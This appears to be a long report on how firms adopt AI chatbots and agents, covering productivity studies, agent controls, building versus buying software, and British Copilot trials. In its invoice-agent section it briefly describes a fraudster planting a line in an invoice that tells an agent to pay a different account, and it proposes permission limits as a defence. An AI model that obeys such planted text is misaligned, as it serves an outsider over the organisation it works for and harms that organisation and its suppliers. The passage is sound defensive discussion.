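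The sums were probably small as well. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, highlights a start-up that went from nothing to $40,000 and four paying customers during the programme. It had no technical staff and used AI to classify jobs, check that they complied with the rules and price its bids.

Kim and colleagues also estimate that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%. Over 2.7 uses, that compounds to

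1.26^2.7 ≈ 1.87,

which is almost exactly the 1.9 from before. So this is the same result in different units, and it is no evidence that any particular use pays off. It also assumes that the workshops raised revenue only by increasing the number of uses.

According to the registration, the workshops also explicitly encouraged founders to apply AI throughout the firm, so the experiment can't separate the effect of showing them where to look for uses from the effect of telling them to look. A manager who wants to copy the approach has to find good examples from similar firms if the examples matter most, but a weekly reminder might be enough if the encouragement matters most.

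thinkingaides, in *The Mapping Problem*, a commentary drafted with several chatbots, reports that firms gained about equally whether or not their founders had a technical background. That supports the view that the founders lacked knowledge of where to use AI more than the skill to use it.

The same commentary points out that the researchers counted tasks without measuring how well firms did them. This matters because Kim and colleagues draw on the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. In this theory, a product works only if every step goes right. If each of five steps goes right 95% of the time, the whole process succeeds in

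0.95^5 ≈ 77%

of cases. If the firm hands one step to an AI that gets it right only 80% of the time, the figure falls to 65%, however much time it saves. One firm in the study used AI to plan clinical trials, where a misread rule could be very expensive, and ten weeks would be too short for most such mistakes to come to light.

On average, founders asked for about $220,000 less capital. This figure reflects their plans, and the programme ended before anyone could see whether they managed with less.

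### Firms that started with AI

Some firms never had to rearrange their work because they built their business around AI from the beginning. *AI-Native Firms* (Hyunjin Kim and Rembrand Koning, 2026) studies such start-ups, comparing firms of the same age and industry. Its sample includes companies from Y Combinator, a start-up programme, and other American start-ups that first raised venture capital between 2020 and 2024.

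The AI-native firms had 25% fewer staff. Engineers made up a 13% larger share of them, while the shares of managers and entry-level staff were each about 15% smaller. If 40% of the staff at an ordinary start-up were engineers, for example, an AI-native one would have about 45%. The AI-native firms also had half a level less hierarchy. Investors valued the two kinds of firm about equally, so the AI-native ones were worth about a third more per employee (1/0.75 ≈ 1.33).

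But a valuation is an investor's guess about the future, and investors were very keen on AI in those years. It also leaves out what the firm pays for computing. A start-up that employs 15 people instead of 20 and spends the difference on AI models has fewer staff but not necessarily lower costs.

Kim and Koning distinguish between using AI to do the firm's work and building it into what the firm sells. A legal start-up would be doing the first if it gave its lawyers a chatbot, and the second if it sold a program that drafts contracts, which would let it take on a thousand more clients without hiring more lawyers. They conclude from product descriptions and job adverts that building AI into the product is a main reason these firms stay small. An established law firm therefore won't become such a company by buying AI licences for its lawyers. It would have to sell something different, which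 might reduce the hours it bills.

### Firms with inherited structures

It is unclear whether the case-study workshops would work at an established firm, and Kim, Kim and Koning are cautious about this. The founders of a start-up with five employees can change how it works over a weekend. To drop the approval of small settlements, the housing association needs the manager who approves them, the finance director and perhaps the auditor to agree. Each step in an old process also tends to be someone's job, and sometimes has a purpose that people remember only after the step is removed.

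Interviews give some idea of what larger companies have done instead. For the Belfer Center's *The AI Value Levers*, a researcher interviewed 30 executives about 22 uses of generative AI that they considered successful. In 91% of these, AI took over work that staff had done before, and 64% shortened the time a process took from start to finish. Some of the uses that shortened a process were aimed at an obvious bottleneck. Regeneration.VC, a small venture capital firm, receives hundreds of proposals a month, more than its few partners could consider properly. AI now extracts the facts they need for a first decision. Because this had been the slowest step, the time saved goes straight into considering more proposals.

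The executives came from the researcher's own contacts and talked about their successes, so the interviews can't show how often such projects fail. They do show that the benefit depends heavily on how firms use the saved hours. The Belfer Center paper distinguishes reducing the labour needed per unit of output from reducing costs. Costs fall only if the firm employs fewer people, while output rises if the same people do more.

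Aprio, an accounting and consulting company, has chosen growth. It is spending $300 million on AI over five years and says that this frees about 20,000 more hours every four months, which it wants to use to take on clients without hiring. Is that a good deal? If each batch of hours stays free for the rest of the five years, the total comes to

20,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 15) = 2.4 million hours,

at a cost of $125 each. If each batch counts only once, the total is 300,000 hours at $1,000 each. The first reading is more plausible, and the programme presumably brings other benefits, but a figure for hours saved means little until the firm says how long they stay saved and who uses them.

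Large companies seem less pleased with AI than smaller ones. The Belfer Center paper cites a Wharton business school survey in which 74% of firms reported a positive return on generative AI, but only 57% of those with revenue of at least $2 billion did. One of the survey's authors said the answers reflected the "vibe", so the gap may be due as much to how strictly large firms keep accounts as to their results.

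Evidence on older kinds of AI points the other way. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) summarises a study by Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson, who followed American companies from 2010 to 2018. Those that invested in AI grew faster, mainly through new products, and the growth was concentrated among the larger ones. The companies investing in AI hired their own specialists, so they had probably already decided what they wanted AI for, and successful companies may also have been more able to afford those specialists. Size by itself does not seem to be the obstacle, but long-established ways of working might be, and manufacturing offers a way to check.

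### The productivity J-curve

When firms rearrange their work, their productivity often falls before it rises. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described this pattern as the productivity J-curve in 2021. Part of it comes from how productivity is measured. When employees spend months writing new procedures and cleaning data, their wages count as a cost, but the procedures do not count as output because the firm does not sell them. Later the firm benefits from the procedures without paying for them again, so its measured productivity is higher than it would be if they counted as equipment.

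The rest of the dip is a real loss, because staff make mistakes with unfamiliar methods and half-finished work piles up. The table shows an invented firm with 100 employees who each made one unit a year before the change.

| Year | Staff making the product | Units made by each | Total output | Output per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 0.95 | 85.5 | 0.86 |
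| 2 | 95 | 1.05 | 99.75 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 100 | 1.15 | 115 | 1.15 |

In the first year, ten people design the new process and the other 90 work a little slower while they learn it. Output falls by 14.5 units. The designers would otherwise have produced ten of these, but their design work will be useful later. The other 4.5 are lost to slower work. By the end of the third year, the firm has gained 15 units and lost 14.75, so it has only just broken even. A firm that gave up after the first year would have lost 14.5 units and gained nothing.

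McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such a dip among tens of thousands of American manufacturing businesses in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*. They worked with the Census Bureau, using its surveys of manufacturers about AI for 2017 and 2021 and performance data up to 2022. The AI was mostly prediction software, such as a camera system that learns to spot faulty parts, and they note in an earlier draft that it predates generative AI.

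The study measured AI use with an index. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher produced 1.33% less from the same labour, machines and materials. Well-run plants are probably more likely to adopt AI, which would hide some of the loss. To get around this, the study used the fact that plants adopted AI more often if a lack of AI skills had not held them back, and it estimated a loss of around 44%.

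That figure applies only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on having the skills, and McElheran and colleagues do not think it is typical. The method also assumes that those skills affect productivity only through AI, which is hard to verify, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

They also found signs of disruption. Plants that used AI held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and at first cut jobs. The extra half-finished goods are consistent with some steps speeding up while the next ones do not, though a plant may also build up stock on purpose while it changes its machines.

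Older plants accounted for much of the loss. About half of their loss was associated with abandoning structured management practices that had worked well before, such as those of lean manufacturing. A lean plant makes goods to order, keeps little stock, and relies on workers to spot problems and deal with them at once. Prediction software instead suits plants that forecast demand and produce for stock. A plant that installs this software and lets its old routines lapse could end up with neither method working properly. This is one plausible explanation, but the result does not show why the plants dropped the practices.

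Young firms did better, especially start-ups that aimed to grow. Among younger plants, those one standard deviation higher on the index increased output per worker by about 2% more between 2017 and 2021. AI use was also associated with employment growth of 0.8% over the four years, while employment across manufacturing fell by 1.5%. McElheran and colleagues control for the size of each business, so size alone does not explain the difference between old and young plants. Electrification showed a similar pattern, with the biggest gains coming from newly built plants.

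The later gains apply only to plants that survived. A plant that closed in 2019 cannot report growth in 2021, so the survivors' average is higher than a plant could expect when it started using AI. The researchers also don't know the exact year each plant adopted AI, so they cannot tell how long the dip lasted.

A plant's own accounts may not show AI's effects on the rest of the firm. McElheran and colleagues estimate that plants without AI had 40% higher output per worker if they belonged to a firm that used it elsewhere. The estimate comes from a similar method to the 44%, so its size is just as uncertain. But if the estimate is even partly right, a firm that judged AI only by the plant where it was installed could abandon it while it was raising output at other plants.

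The initial dip in the J-curve should be shallower for a chatbot than for a factory system, since a firm can hand out accounts without stopping a production line. Firms can also use the J-curve to excuse a lack of results. Most executives report that AI has not yet changed their firm's sales per employee, which is what one would see at the start of a J-curve, but also if the firm had bought licences and changed nothing else. Whether a rise is likely depends on whether the firm is redesigning its work in the meantime. If ten people have left their usual jobs to redesign how the firm handles claims, their work could raise output later. If nobody is doing this kind of work, the firm is not in the dip of a J-curve, and waiting will not help.

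## When AI works through the firm's own systems

When a caseworker uses a chatbot, a person still enters the answer in the firm's records. An AI agent can make the entry itself, so a mistake goes straight into the accounts or out to a customer. Before an agent starts, the firm has to decide what it may access and change, who checks its work and who is responsible for the result.

### One invoice, with a chatbot and with an agent

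If a roofing contractor emails the housing association an invoice for $4,800, a clerk with a chatbot can paste in the text and ask for the supplier, the amount and the due date. The clerk then checks the repairs database to see whether the contractor did the work, enters the invoice in the accounting system and sends it to a manager for approval. The association's only new decision is whether clerks may paste invoices into that chatbot.

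An agent could read the email, find the matching order and repair, enter the invoice and schedule the payment. To do this, it needs an account. *Cyber* (2026), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, warns that agents often need access to a user's computer, applications and accounts. If the agent works through the clerk's login, it can do everything the clerk can, and the records will show the clerk's name beside the agent's payments. A separate account avoids both problems, but someone has to set it up and be able to shut it off.

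The association also has to choose the account's permissions. The agent needs to read suppliers' bank details but not change them. Outsiders write the invoices, and a fraudster could add a line telling the agent to pay a different account. Instructing the agent to ignore such lines may not work. If the accounting system refuses changes to bank details from the agent's account, the fraud fails even if the agent follows the fraudster's line.

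If the association keeps half its repair records on paper, the agent can't tell whether anyone fixed the roof. The association must either make those records available to the agent or have a person handle every invoice that has no matching digital record. It also needs a log of what the agent read and changed, so that staff can undo a wrong entry or explain it to an auditor.

Who checks the payments, and which ones? Checking everything would use up much of the time saved. A check is worth its cost when

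p × q × L > c,

where p is the chance that the agent got the invoice wrong, q is the chance that the checker notices, L is the loss from a mistake and c is the cost of checking. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time, a clerk catches 80% of mistakes and a check costs $3, then checking pays for any invoice above

3 / (0.01 × 0.8) = $375,

assuming a mistake loses the whole amount. With an error rate of 0.1%, the limit rises to $3,750. But the association can only learn the error rate by checking, and a fraudster who discovers the limit will send invoices just below it, so it should also check some small ones at random.

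Finally, someone has to be responsible for what the agent does. Many organisations already require one person to enter a payment and another to approve it, and an agent that does both removes that protection. If it pays the contractor twice, the clerk may blame the agent, while the manager may say the clerk was in charge of it. The association needs to name the responsible person before this happens, and give them time to read the log and the authority to stop the agent.

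### Do agents depend more on the employer?

A clerk can start using a chatbot alone, but only the employer can make most of the decisions above, so agents should spread less through worker-led use than chatbots do. The main obstacles that firms report in Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* fit this: integration with existing systems (46%), access to good data (42%) and managing the change (39%). Anthropic sells agents, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard they are to install.

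OpenAI released Codex, an agent for programming, in April 2025, and people now also use it to draft documents and analyse data. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied everyone who had used ChatGPT or Codex over four weeks to June 2026. Codex users made up 17.3% of those with an organisation's account, less than 1% of those with a personal account, and nearly all of OpenAI's own staff. The researchers, who are OpenAI employees or paid contractors, argue that use would be similar everywhere if only the model's ability mattered. They attribute the differences to access to files and systems, what managers expect, staff skills and arrangements for reviewing the work.

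That comparison is weaker than it looks. Many people with personal accounts ask ChatGPT for recipes and have no work to delegate, while people with an organisation's account are mostly at work and some of them write software. OpenAI's staff can use as much AI as they like and know the product unusually well. The timing inside OpenAI is more informative. In January 2026 its legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex. By early April Codex produced about 20% of their AI output, measured in tokens, and within another month about 75%. The company was running training sessions and collecting feedback at the time, though Codex was also improving.

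Outside OpenAI, a minority does most of the work with agents. The average engineer with an organisation's account gets 26.8% of their AI output from Codex, yet Codex produces 88.3% of all the AI output of these engineers. Both figures would come out about right if 27 engineers in 100 used only Codex and each generated 20 times as much text as the 73 who used only ChatGPT:

(27 × 20) / (27 × 20 + 73) ≈ 88%.

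A firm that looks only at total tokens could conclude that its engineers had moved to agents when three quarters of them had not.

The best evidence against the argument also comes from engineers, who often bring in agents themselves. Temporal, a software vendor, surveyed 550 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Britain for its *State of Development 2026*, which describes people finding their own ways to use agents, "mostly alone and often guessing". Agents are also common in public code, where much of the work happens without an employer. *Agentic Much?* (2026) looked for files that coding agents leave behind in projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and found them in 12.1% of projects. The share was 17.2% in the projects of the twenty largest organisations in the sample and 25.8% at Microsoft, which sells a coding agent. These figures miss private code and any agent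 that leaves no files.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) counted 16.5 million public code changes credited to an AI tool in September 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier. Developers don't have to credit the tool, and some changes appear twice in the count, so the growth is more reliable than the total.

Engineers can do this because their employers made the necessary decisions for human programmers years ago. A programmer usually works on a copy of the code, the system records every change, and automated tests and a colleague check the work before it reaches customers. An agent can work under the same arrangement with few additions. An invoice clerk, however, has no test copy of the firm's bank account. Worker-led agents are therefore likely to appear first in jobs where mistakes are easy to see and undo, and software is the clearest case.

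A clerk who is logged in to the accounting system could let an agent control the browser without asking anyone, unless the employer blocks it. So agents depend on the employer's systems more than on its consent. An unapproved agent can also do more damage than an unapproved chatbot, because it acts with the employee's access.

Agents may make it easier for firms to learn from their staff. In Codex, a user can save a procedure as a "skill", a file of instructions that colleagues can run. A clerk who has worked out how to match roofing invoices could pass on the method without explaining it. In the week to 11 June 2026, 30.4% of Codex users with an organisation's account used at least one skill, compared with 96.2% of those at OpenAI. Many skills come with Codex, so the share who reuse a colleague's method is lower.

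### How many firms use agents

Much of the current evidence comes from companies that sell agents or advice about them. The most detailed is *The state of AI in 2026*, from the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June. IDC (2026), a market research company with customers in the technology industry, surveyed organisations with at least 500 employees. EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (2026) reports a survey by Genpact, which runs business processes for other companies and sells AI services.

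| Figure | What it counts | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Respondents whose organisations have revenue above $1 billion and are scaling agents in at least one business function | May to June 2026 | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| 22% | The same for smaller organisations | May to June 2026 | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| 74% | Organisations with at least 500 employees that have deployed at least one agent | April 2026 | IDC |
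| 79% | Respondents who report agents in production | Published November 2026 | EconoTimes |
| 20% | Respondents in the same survey who say their organisations use agents broadly and consistently | Published November 2026 | EconoTimes |

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "deployed" and "scaling" as the same thing. A bank with one agent that resets passwords has deployed an agent, but in McKinsey's survey it would probably still count as experimenting or piloting. None of these figures describes the average firm, because no more than a fifth of American firms used any kind of AI when IDC and McKinsey began their surveys, according to Grundy and Breaux.

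According to Tinkoff and colleagues, the share of large organisations scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%. This fits the argument that agents need connected data and technical staff, which large firms more often have. Forty-seven percent of respondents said their organisations were scaling chatbots, compared with about two in ten for agents and a similar share for coding agents. Agents are newer, however, so some of the gap may close by itself. Firms that do scale agents do so in only a few functions. The highest share scaling agents in any single function was 12%, in IT.

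The respondents were not a random sample. McKinsey weighted their answers by each country's share of world output, but this does not correct for AI enthusiasts being more willing to answer. Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as scaling.

Eighty percent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. Six percent credited AI with at least 5% of profit and called its value significant. Nearly three quarters of this group said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned how work flows, compared with a quarter of the other respondents. This fits the earlier evidence on bottlenecks but only weakly supports it, because the same person judged both the redesign and the profit. In 2025, 32% expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only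 14% said it had. That year, 39% expected cuts in the year to come.

Newer surveys suggest that firms have become more careful about letting agents act alone. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat of firms that run autonomous agents. The share that let agents make some changes to live systems after automated tests alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The two surveys may have had different respondents, and because the figures include plans, some firms may only have postponed theirs. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) links such controls to greater reported savings. However, EY sells advice on these controls, and firms that control agents well are probably better run in other ways too,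 which could explain some of the savings.

### Building software instead of buying it

Coding agents also give firms an alternative to buying software. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because its staff could make what it needed with coding agents. The share ranged from 41% in technology companies to 17% in the public and social sector. Respondents could answer yes for a single small feature, and the question went only to people whose organisations already used AI.

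Retool reports a similar figure, 35%, for teams that had already replaced at least one subscription product with their own software. Retool sells tools for building software, and most of the 817 customers and other builders it surveyed already favoured building their own. Small firms that made the switch cut their software costs by 40% to 80%, according to PYMNTS's *SMBs Swap Pricey SaaS Contracts for AI-Built Apps*.

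A fair comparison has to include more than the subscription. Malo and colleagues set out the costs on both sides. A buyer pays the price each month, plus the cost of connecting the product, administering it and being tied to the vendor. A builder pays to write the software, check it, move the data, host it and maintain it, and bears the expected cost of failures. Say the housing association pays $400 a month for a program that books repair appointments, and $1,000 to connect it. Over three years, buying costs

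36 × 400 + 1,000 = $15,400.

To build its own, it might spend $1,500 on writing the program with a coding agent, $2,000 on checking it, $1,000 on moving the data, and $250 a month on hosting and upkeep, with a 5% chance of a failure that costs $20,000:

1,500 + 2,000 + 1,000 + 36 × 250 + 0.05 × 20,000 = $14,500.

Building is slightly cheaper, but if upkeep costs $50 a month more than expected, the total for building rises to $16,300 and buying becomes cheaper. Writing the program is only a tenth of the cost, so a free coding agent would save the association at most $1,500. Coding agents will affect this decision much more if they also make checking and maintenance cheap.

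So far, national figures show no move away from buying software. Malo and colleagues report that packaged software rose from 46.3% of American firms' software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that firms wrote for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. But the statistics value in-house software by what firms pay their programmers, so the figure would not change if the same programmers wrote twice as much. In a 2026 survey of developers, 18.6% of those who built software in-house said they were replacing a vendor. Far more were writing small scripts or tools for their team, many of which their employers would probably never have bought. In Futurum Group's *Enterprises Maintain 56% Build-In-House Preference Despite SaaS Strengths* (2026), 56.0% of 830 IT decision-makers preferred to build most applications in-house, compared with 56.6% six months earlier.

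Writing a program is much quicker than making it dependable. Malo and colleagues describe the Craft suite, in which volunteers and AI agents set out to recreate 12 well-known programs, including Photoshop, Word and Excel. They produced 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days. The typical program is 50% ready for real work, according to the project's own plans.

Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, expects the balance between buying and building software to shift most for simple utilities and for custom programs that give a firm an edge, and least for regulated or critical systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took a similar view, according to The Record's *Vibe coding could reshape SaaS industry and add security risks*. The centre thought it possible that the only subscription vendors to survive would be those that are critical to their customers, meet legal requirements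 or hold data from many customers. Investors sold software shares heavily in February 2026 on such fears. Selland (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse May Be Overstated, But It’s Not Wrong*, wrote in November that the shares had rebounded, but still expected firms' core systems to lose ground one task at a time.

Spreadsheet vendors competed with each other for buyers. Now the buyer's own staff can compete with vendors by building narrow tools with a coding agent, and the threat alone may bring prices down. The firm still buys the coding agent on the market, but it takes over work that vendors used to do, including co-invention. Home-made software also fits the firm's existing habits, so, unlike an ERP system, it may preserve a procedure that the department should have dropped.

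Many software vendors charge per user, and IDC points out that this stops making sense when agents use the software on people's behalf. If the association's agent enters the invoices, the association may need four accounting licences instead of ten. The vendor will presumably start charging per transaction, so the association should not count on keeping the whole saving.

A firm that builds its own software also has to keep it secure. The cyber security centre warned that AI-written code can be unreliable, hard to maintain and open to attack, and Computer Weekly quotes its view that such code is for now an "intolerable risk" for many organisations. Vendors sell insecure software too, but a vendor with thousands of customers has more people looking for faults and can send everyone the same repair. If a fault in the association's booking program exposes tenants' addresses, only the association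 can fix it. Retool found that many people build such tools without their IT department's oversight, so the association may not know the program exists. If the employee who built it with an agent has left without documenting it, the association will have to pay someone to work out how it works before repairing it.

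## What planners inside an organisation have to do differently

Suppose the housing association replaces its payroll program. Someone lists the requirements, such as paying 200 people on the 28th of each month and reporting their tax. Suppliers bid, the association chooses one, and a project team moves the data, trains three clerks and switches off the old program. The project has an end date, and it succeeds if everyone gets paid.

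This kind of plan suits some AI, such as a tool that only writes up meetings, because the buyer can check beforehand whether it is accurate enough for its price. British probation services have used AI to summarise more than 150,000 meetings, according to *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026), a report from the Government Digital Service, the British government's central technology team. A general assistant such as ChatGPT or Copilot is harder to plan for.

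### Planning for a product that keeps changing

Staff find many uses only once they have the tool, so nobody can write a full list of requirements in advance. *How Organizations Use AI* describes firms that have already bought ChatGPT as still learning where it belongs in their workflow. If the association had made a list in January, it would have included letters to tenants. It would probably have missed a use that a caseworker might try in April, such as pasting in a month's complaints to see which ones come from the same leaking pipe.

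AI products also change during a project. In July 2024 British officials compared AI coding assistants and judged two of them the most mature. They tested these two from November to February, but by the time they wrote their report, the Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial*, other tools met the same needs. During another trial in autumn 2024, Microsoft renamed an app and added agents, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). The agents came too late for the evaluators to study, and some departments struggled to keep up with the changes.

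Installing a chatbot also does less to ensure that people use it than installing payroll software did. Clerks had to use the new payroll program because the old one was gone, but staff who have a chatbot can still write letters the way they did before.

| Planning question | Payroll program | General AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What is it for? | The buyer knows before the purchase | Users find out much of this afterwards |
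| Which product? | One choice for many years | A choice to review at least once a year |
| When does the work end? | When the old program goes off | No end date, but fixed dates for review |
| What counts as success? | The program runs and everyone is on it | Some piece of work gets done sooner, better or more cheaply |
| What does it cost? | Mostly licences and installation | Licences, plus training and redesign while use deepens |

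### What the British Copilot trials measured

An organisation can run a pilot before buying a licence for everyone, but what it learns depends on what the pilot measures. The cross-government trial gave Copilot to 20,000 staff in 12 organisations from 30 September to 31 December 2024. The Government Digital Service collected usage figures from Microsoft's dashboard and ran a survey near the end, which 7,115 people answered. Respondents chose a range for the time Copilot saved them each day, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The evaluators took the middle of each range, counted the top range as 60 minutes, and got an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year.

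The people who answered were probably keener than the rest. Only 2% of them had not used Copilot at all, while the dashboard showed that about a fifth of licence holders had not touched it in the previous 30 days. If everyone who didn't answer saved nothing, the average would be

26 × 7,115 / 20,000 ≈ 9 minutes.

The real average is probably between 9 and 26, if people estimated their own time savings correctly. The trial had no comparison group, and the evaluators could not find out how staff spent the time they saved.

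One of the 12 organisations, the Department for Business and Trade, also ran its own evaluation. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers 1,000 licences, about 70% of which went to volunteers and 30% to staff chosen at random. For one week in November, licence holders were to keep a diary of every task they used Copilot for, and 300 returned usable diaries. They noted how long each task took, how long it would have taken without Copilot, whether they used the result, and whether they would have done the task anyway. If they threw the result away, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the evaluators counted the time as a loss. This cut the average saving on summarising research from 1.6 hours per task to 0.8, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of half an hour.

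The department's figures for average savings per task and number of tasks give a rough total of about 610 hours for the 300 diaries, or two hours per person that week. People therefore believed they had saved roughly 25 minutes per working day, almost the same as in the larger trial. The department warns against comparing its results with those of others because the methods differ, and 82% of the diaries came from volunteers.

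Their findings on productivity do differ. The Department for Business and Trade also asked six colleagues without licences, who had noticed no improvement in the productivity of those with Copilot. It then watched 11 people do set tasks, and an analyst marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot. Copilot users summarised reports more accurately and took 13 minutes, compared with 42 for the others. But they took longer to analyse data in Excel and made more mistakes. With only two or three people in each group, one slow person could account for such differences.

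The evaluators found no robust evidence that the saved time was improving productivity, but said that this had not been a key aim and that they had collected little data on it. Their result is therefore weak evidence that Copilot had no effect on output. The larger trial cannot settle the question either, because it relied on staff's own reports of their time and did not measure what they produced.

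A third evaluation, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), added a proper comparison group by comparing survey answers from 1,716 licence holders and 2,535 staff without licences. It estimates that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day, up from 10 to 12 minutes before the analysts adjusted for people's interest in AI. They explain that people keen on AI would otherwise spend longer on such tasks. But the survey took place about five months into the trial, and using Copilot may itself have made people more interested in AI, in which case the adjustment could distort the result.

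The 19 minutes is also an average of separate estimates for eight tasks, which range from 9 to 26 minutes. The eight estimates add up to more than two and a half hours a day, so they must be rough. Of the staff who saved time, 89% said they had used it for other work, but nobody counted that work.

### What to measure

A better pilot would start with something the organisation already counts. The housing association could record how many days it takes to close a complaint and how many tenants have to write again, starting some months before anyone gets a licence. If 20 teams want the tool, the association could give licences to 10, chosen at random, and compare the two groups. Whole teams should get licences together, since one person with Copilot can't change how a team runs its meetings.

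Planners should not set targets for prompt counts, as the Chinese company's quota showed. Hours saved are a better measure, though they can also mislead. According to Wharton Human-AI Research's *GenAI in the Enterprise*, over 70% of the senior leaders surveyed said they measured the return on generative AI. But all three British trials would show a positive return if the department simply multiplied the reported hours saved by a wage.

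### A budget for 1,000 licences

Imagine an organisation that buys 1,000 licences at $30 a month, or $360,000 a year. Suppose 450 people use the tool regularly, and each saves 1.9 hours a week over 46 working weeks:

450 × 1.9 × 46 = 39,330 hours.

The 1.9 hours is a little less than staff reported in the first two British trials. The total of 39 hours per licence is close to what HM Revenue & Customs, the British tax authority, projected after a pilot. *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* (Horton, 2025) reports that the tax authority expected to save two million hours a year, which is 40 hours per licence if it covers all 50,000 licences planned for 2026.

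At $50 an hour, the saved time is worth about $1.97 million, more than five times the cost of the licences. If only a quarter of that time becomes output, the value drops to about $0.49 million. The quarter is an assumption, but time saved in small pieces is hard to use, as the *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) from the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, also warns. Verdict, a technology news site, similarly pointed out that the government could not take any of the cross-government trial's estimated £50 million value out of a budget.

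The tax authority requires 90 minutes of training before it activates a licence. The same rule here would take 1,500 hours, or $75,000. Having two people spend the year redesigning work would add 3,680 hours, or $184,000.

| First year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Output gained, if a quarter of the saved time becomes output | $491,625 |
| Licences | −$360,000 |
| Training | −$75,000 |
| Redesign | −$184,000 |
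| Result | −$127,375 |

A finance director might be tempted to cut the redesign, since the plan would then make about $57,000. But redesign is also the most likely way to raise the share of saved time that becomes output. It pays for itself if it raises that share by

184,000 / 1,966,500 ≈ 9.4 percentage points,

from 25% to a little over 34%. If the share reached 50%, the organisation would gain about $364,000 in the first year. This share affects the result more than the price of the licence does, and it is what the British trials did not measure.

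The budget also bears on what to buy. The 550 people who rarely use the tool cost $198,000 a year. A seller might offer 10% off for a three-year contract, which would come to $972,000. With yearly contracts, the organisation could keep only the 450 licences in regular use after the first year and pay

360,000 + 2 × 162,000 = $684,000.

The organisation would also be free to switch to a better product. Some occasional users become regular ones, so it makes sense to take back only licences that have gone unused for several months and offer them to people who ask. The organisation should also keep its best prompts and instructions in its own files so that it does not lose them if it changes supplier.

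### Which work to redesign first

The best place to start is a process with a known queue, such as settlements waiting for one manager's approval. There must also be demand for more output, or at least other work for the people whose time is freed. The records should already be digital, and mistakes should be easy to spot and reverse. Complaints about repairs might meet all these conditions, but decisions to evict someone fail the last one.

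As Schubert points out, the case for generative AI also depends partly on how productive the work it would displace is, so a firm has to judge it for its own processes. A repairs desk that already books nearly every job within a day has little to gain from redesign and could lose what it does well, as some older American factories seem to have done when they brought in AI.

Staff may already know where the tool is useful. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026), in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in March 2025. In Britain, 55% had used generative AI at work, while 36% said their organisation had adopted AI. In the seven EU countries surveyed, the figures were 65% and 19%. The respondents came from a website that pays people to answer surveys, and the researchers did not weight the answers, so these figures probably overstate AI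 use. Even so, it is evidently common for many staff in a public body to use AI without a formal plan.

To learn from these people, the association first has to make it safe for them to talk about what they do. It could promise not to punish anyone for past use unless they put tenants' data at serious risk, and give them an approved tool straight away. Then it could ask each team to show colleagues one use that worked and one that failed. If several teams show the same use, the association could write it into the official procedure and connect the tool to the records it needs.

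The British evaluations support giving staff time for this. In the Department for Work and Pensions, 89% of users taught themselves by trying things out and 61% learned from colleagues. Some people applied for a licence after a colleague demonstrated the tool. At the Department for Business and Trade, people who had spent at least two hours training themselves were more satisfied, while the department's own sessions made little difference. Keen people are more likely to train themselves, so their enthusiasm may explain part of this result. But interviewees did say the official sessions were too general for their jobs.

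### When to extend a pilot and when to stop

The National Audit Office calls it "a major flaw" to judge experiments by the same value-for-money test as mature software. It also warns that pilots can drift into everyday use without proper controls. Planners can address both points by judging the pilot on what they learn from it and the full rollout on output. They should set the dates and rules before the pilot starts, while nobody has a result to defend.

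| Result after six months | Sensible next step |
|---|---|
| Use is high and the chosen measure has improved | Extend to similar teams and keep measuring |
| Use is high but output is unchanged | Look for the step that holds up the work, change it, and set a new date |
| A few teams do well and the rest barely use the tool | Move licences to the successful teams and find out what they do differently |
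| Use is low everywhere, despite training and support | Stop, and test again when a better product comes out |

The second case is the hardest to judge, because it could be the start of a J-curve or the tool may not help. Before extending the pilot, planners should ask which procedure the team is changing and who is changing it.

Planners also have reason to stop an AI project when the systems it depends on are not in place. The British government has closed some AI pilots to prioritise overhauling its old computer systems, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul*. If an AI project needs data stuck in a 30-year-old system, replacing that system may well be the better use of the money.

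The association should revisit any decision to stop, because a task that this year's model can't do may be easy for the next one. It could keep 50 old complaints with good replies as a test set, and spend an afternoon trying each new model on them. It may also want to let some people keep their licences. At the Department for Business and Trade, neurodivergent staff, such as those with ADHD or dyslexia, were more satisfied with Copilot than other staff, and some users with disabilities found it especially hard to go back to working without it. For them, Copilot may be worth paying for as an aid, even if it doesn't help the average user.

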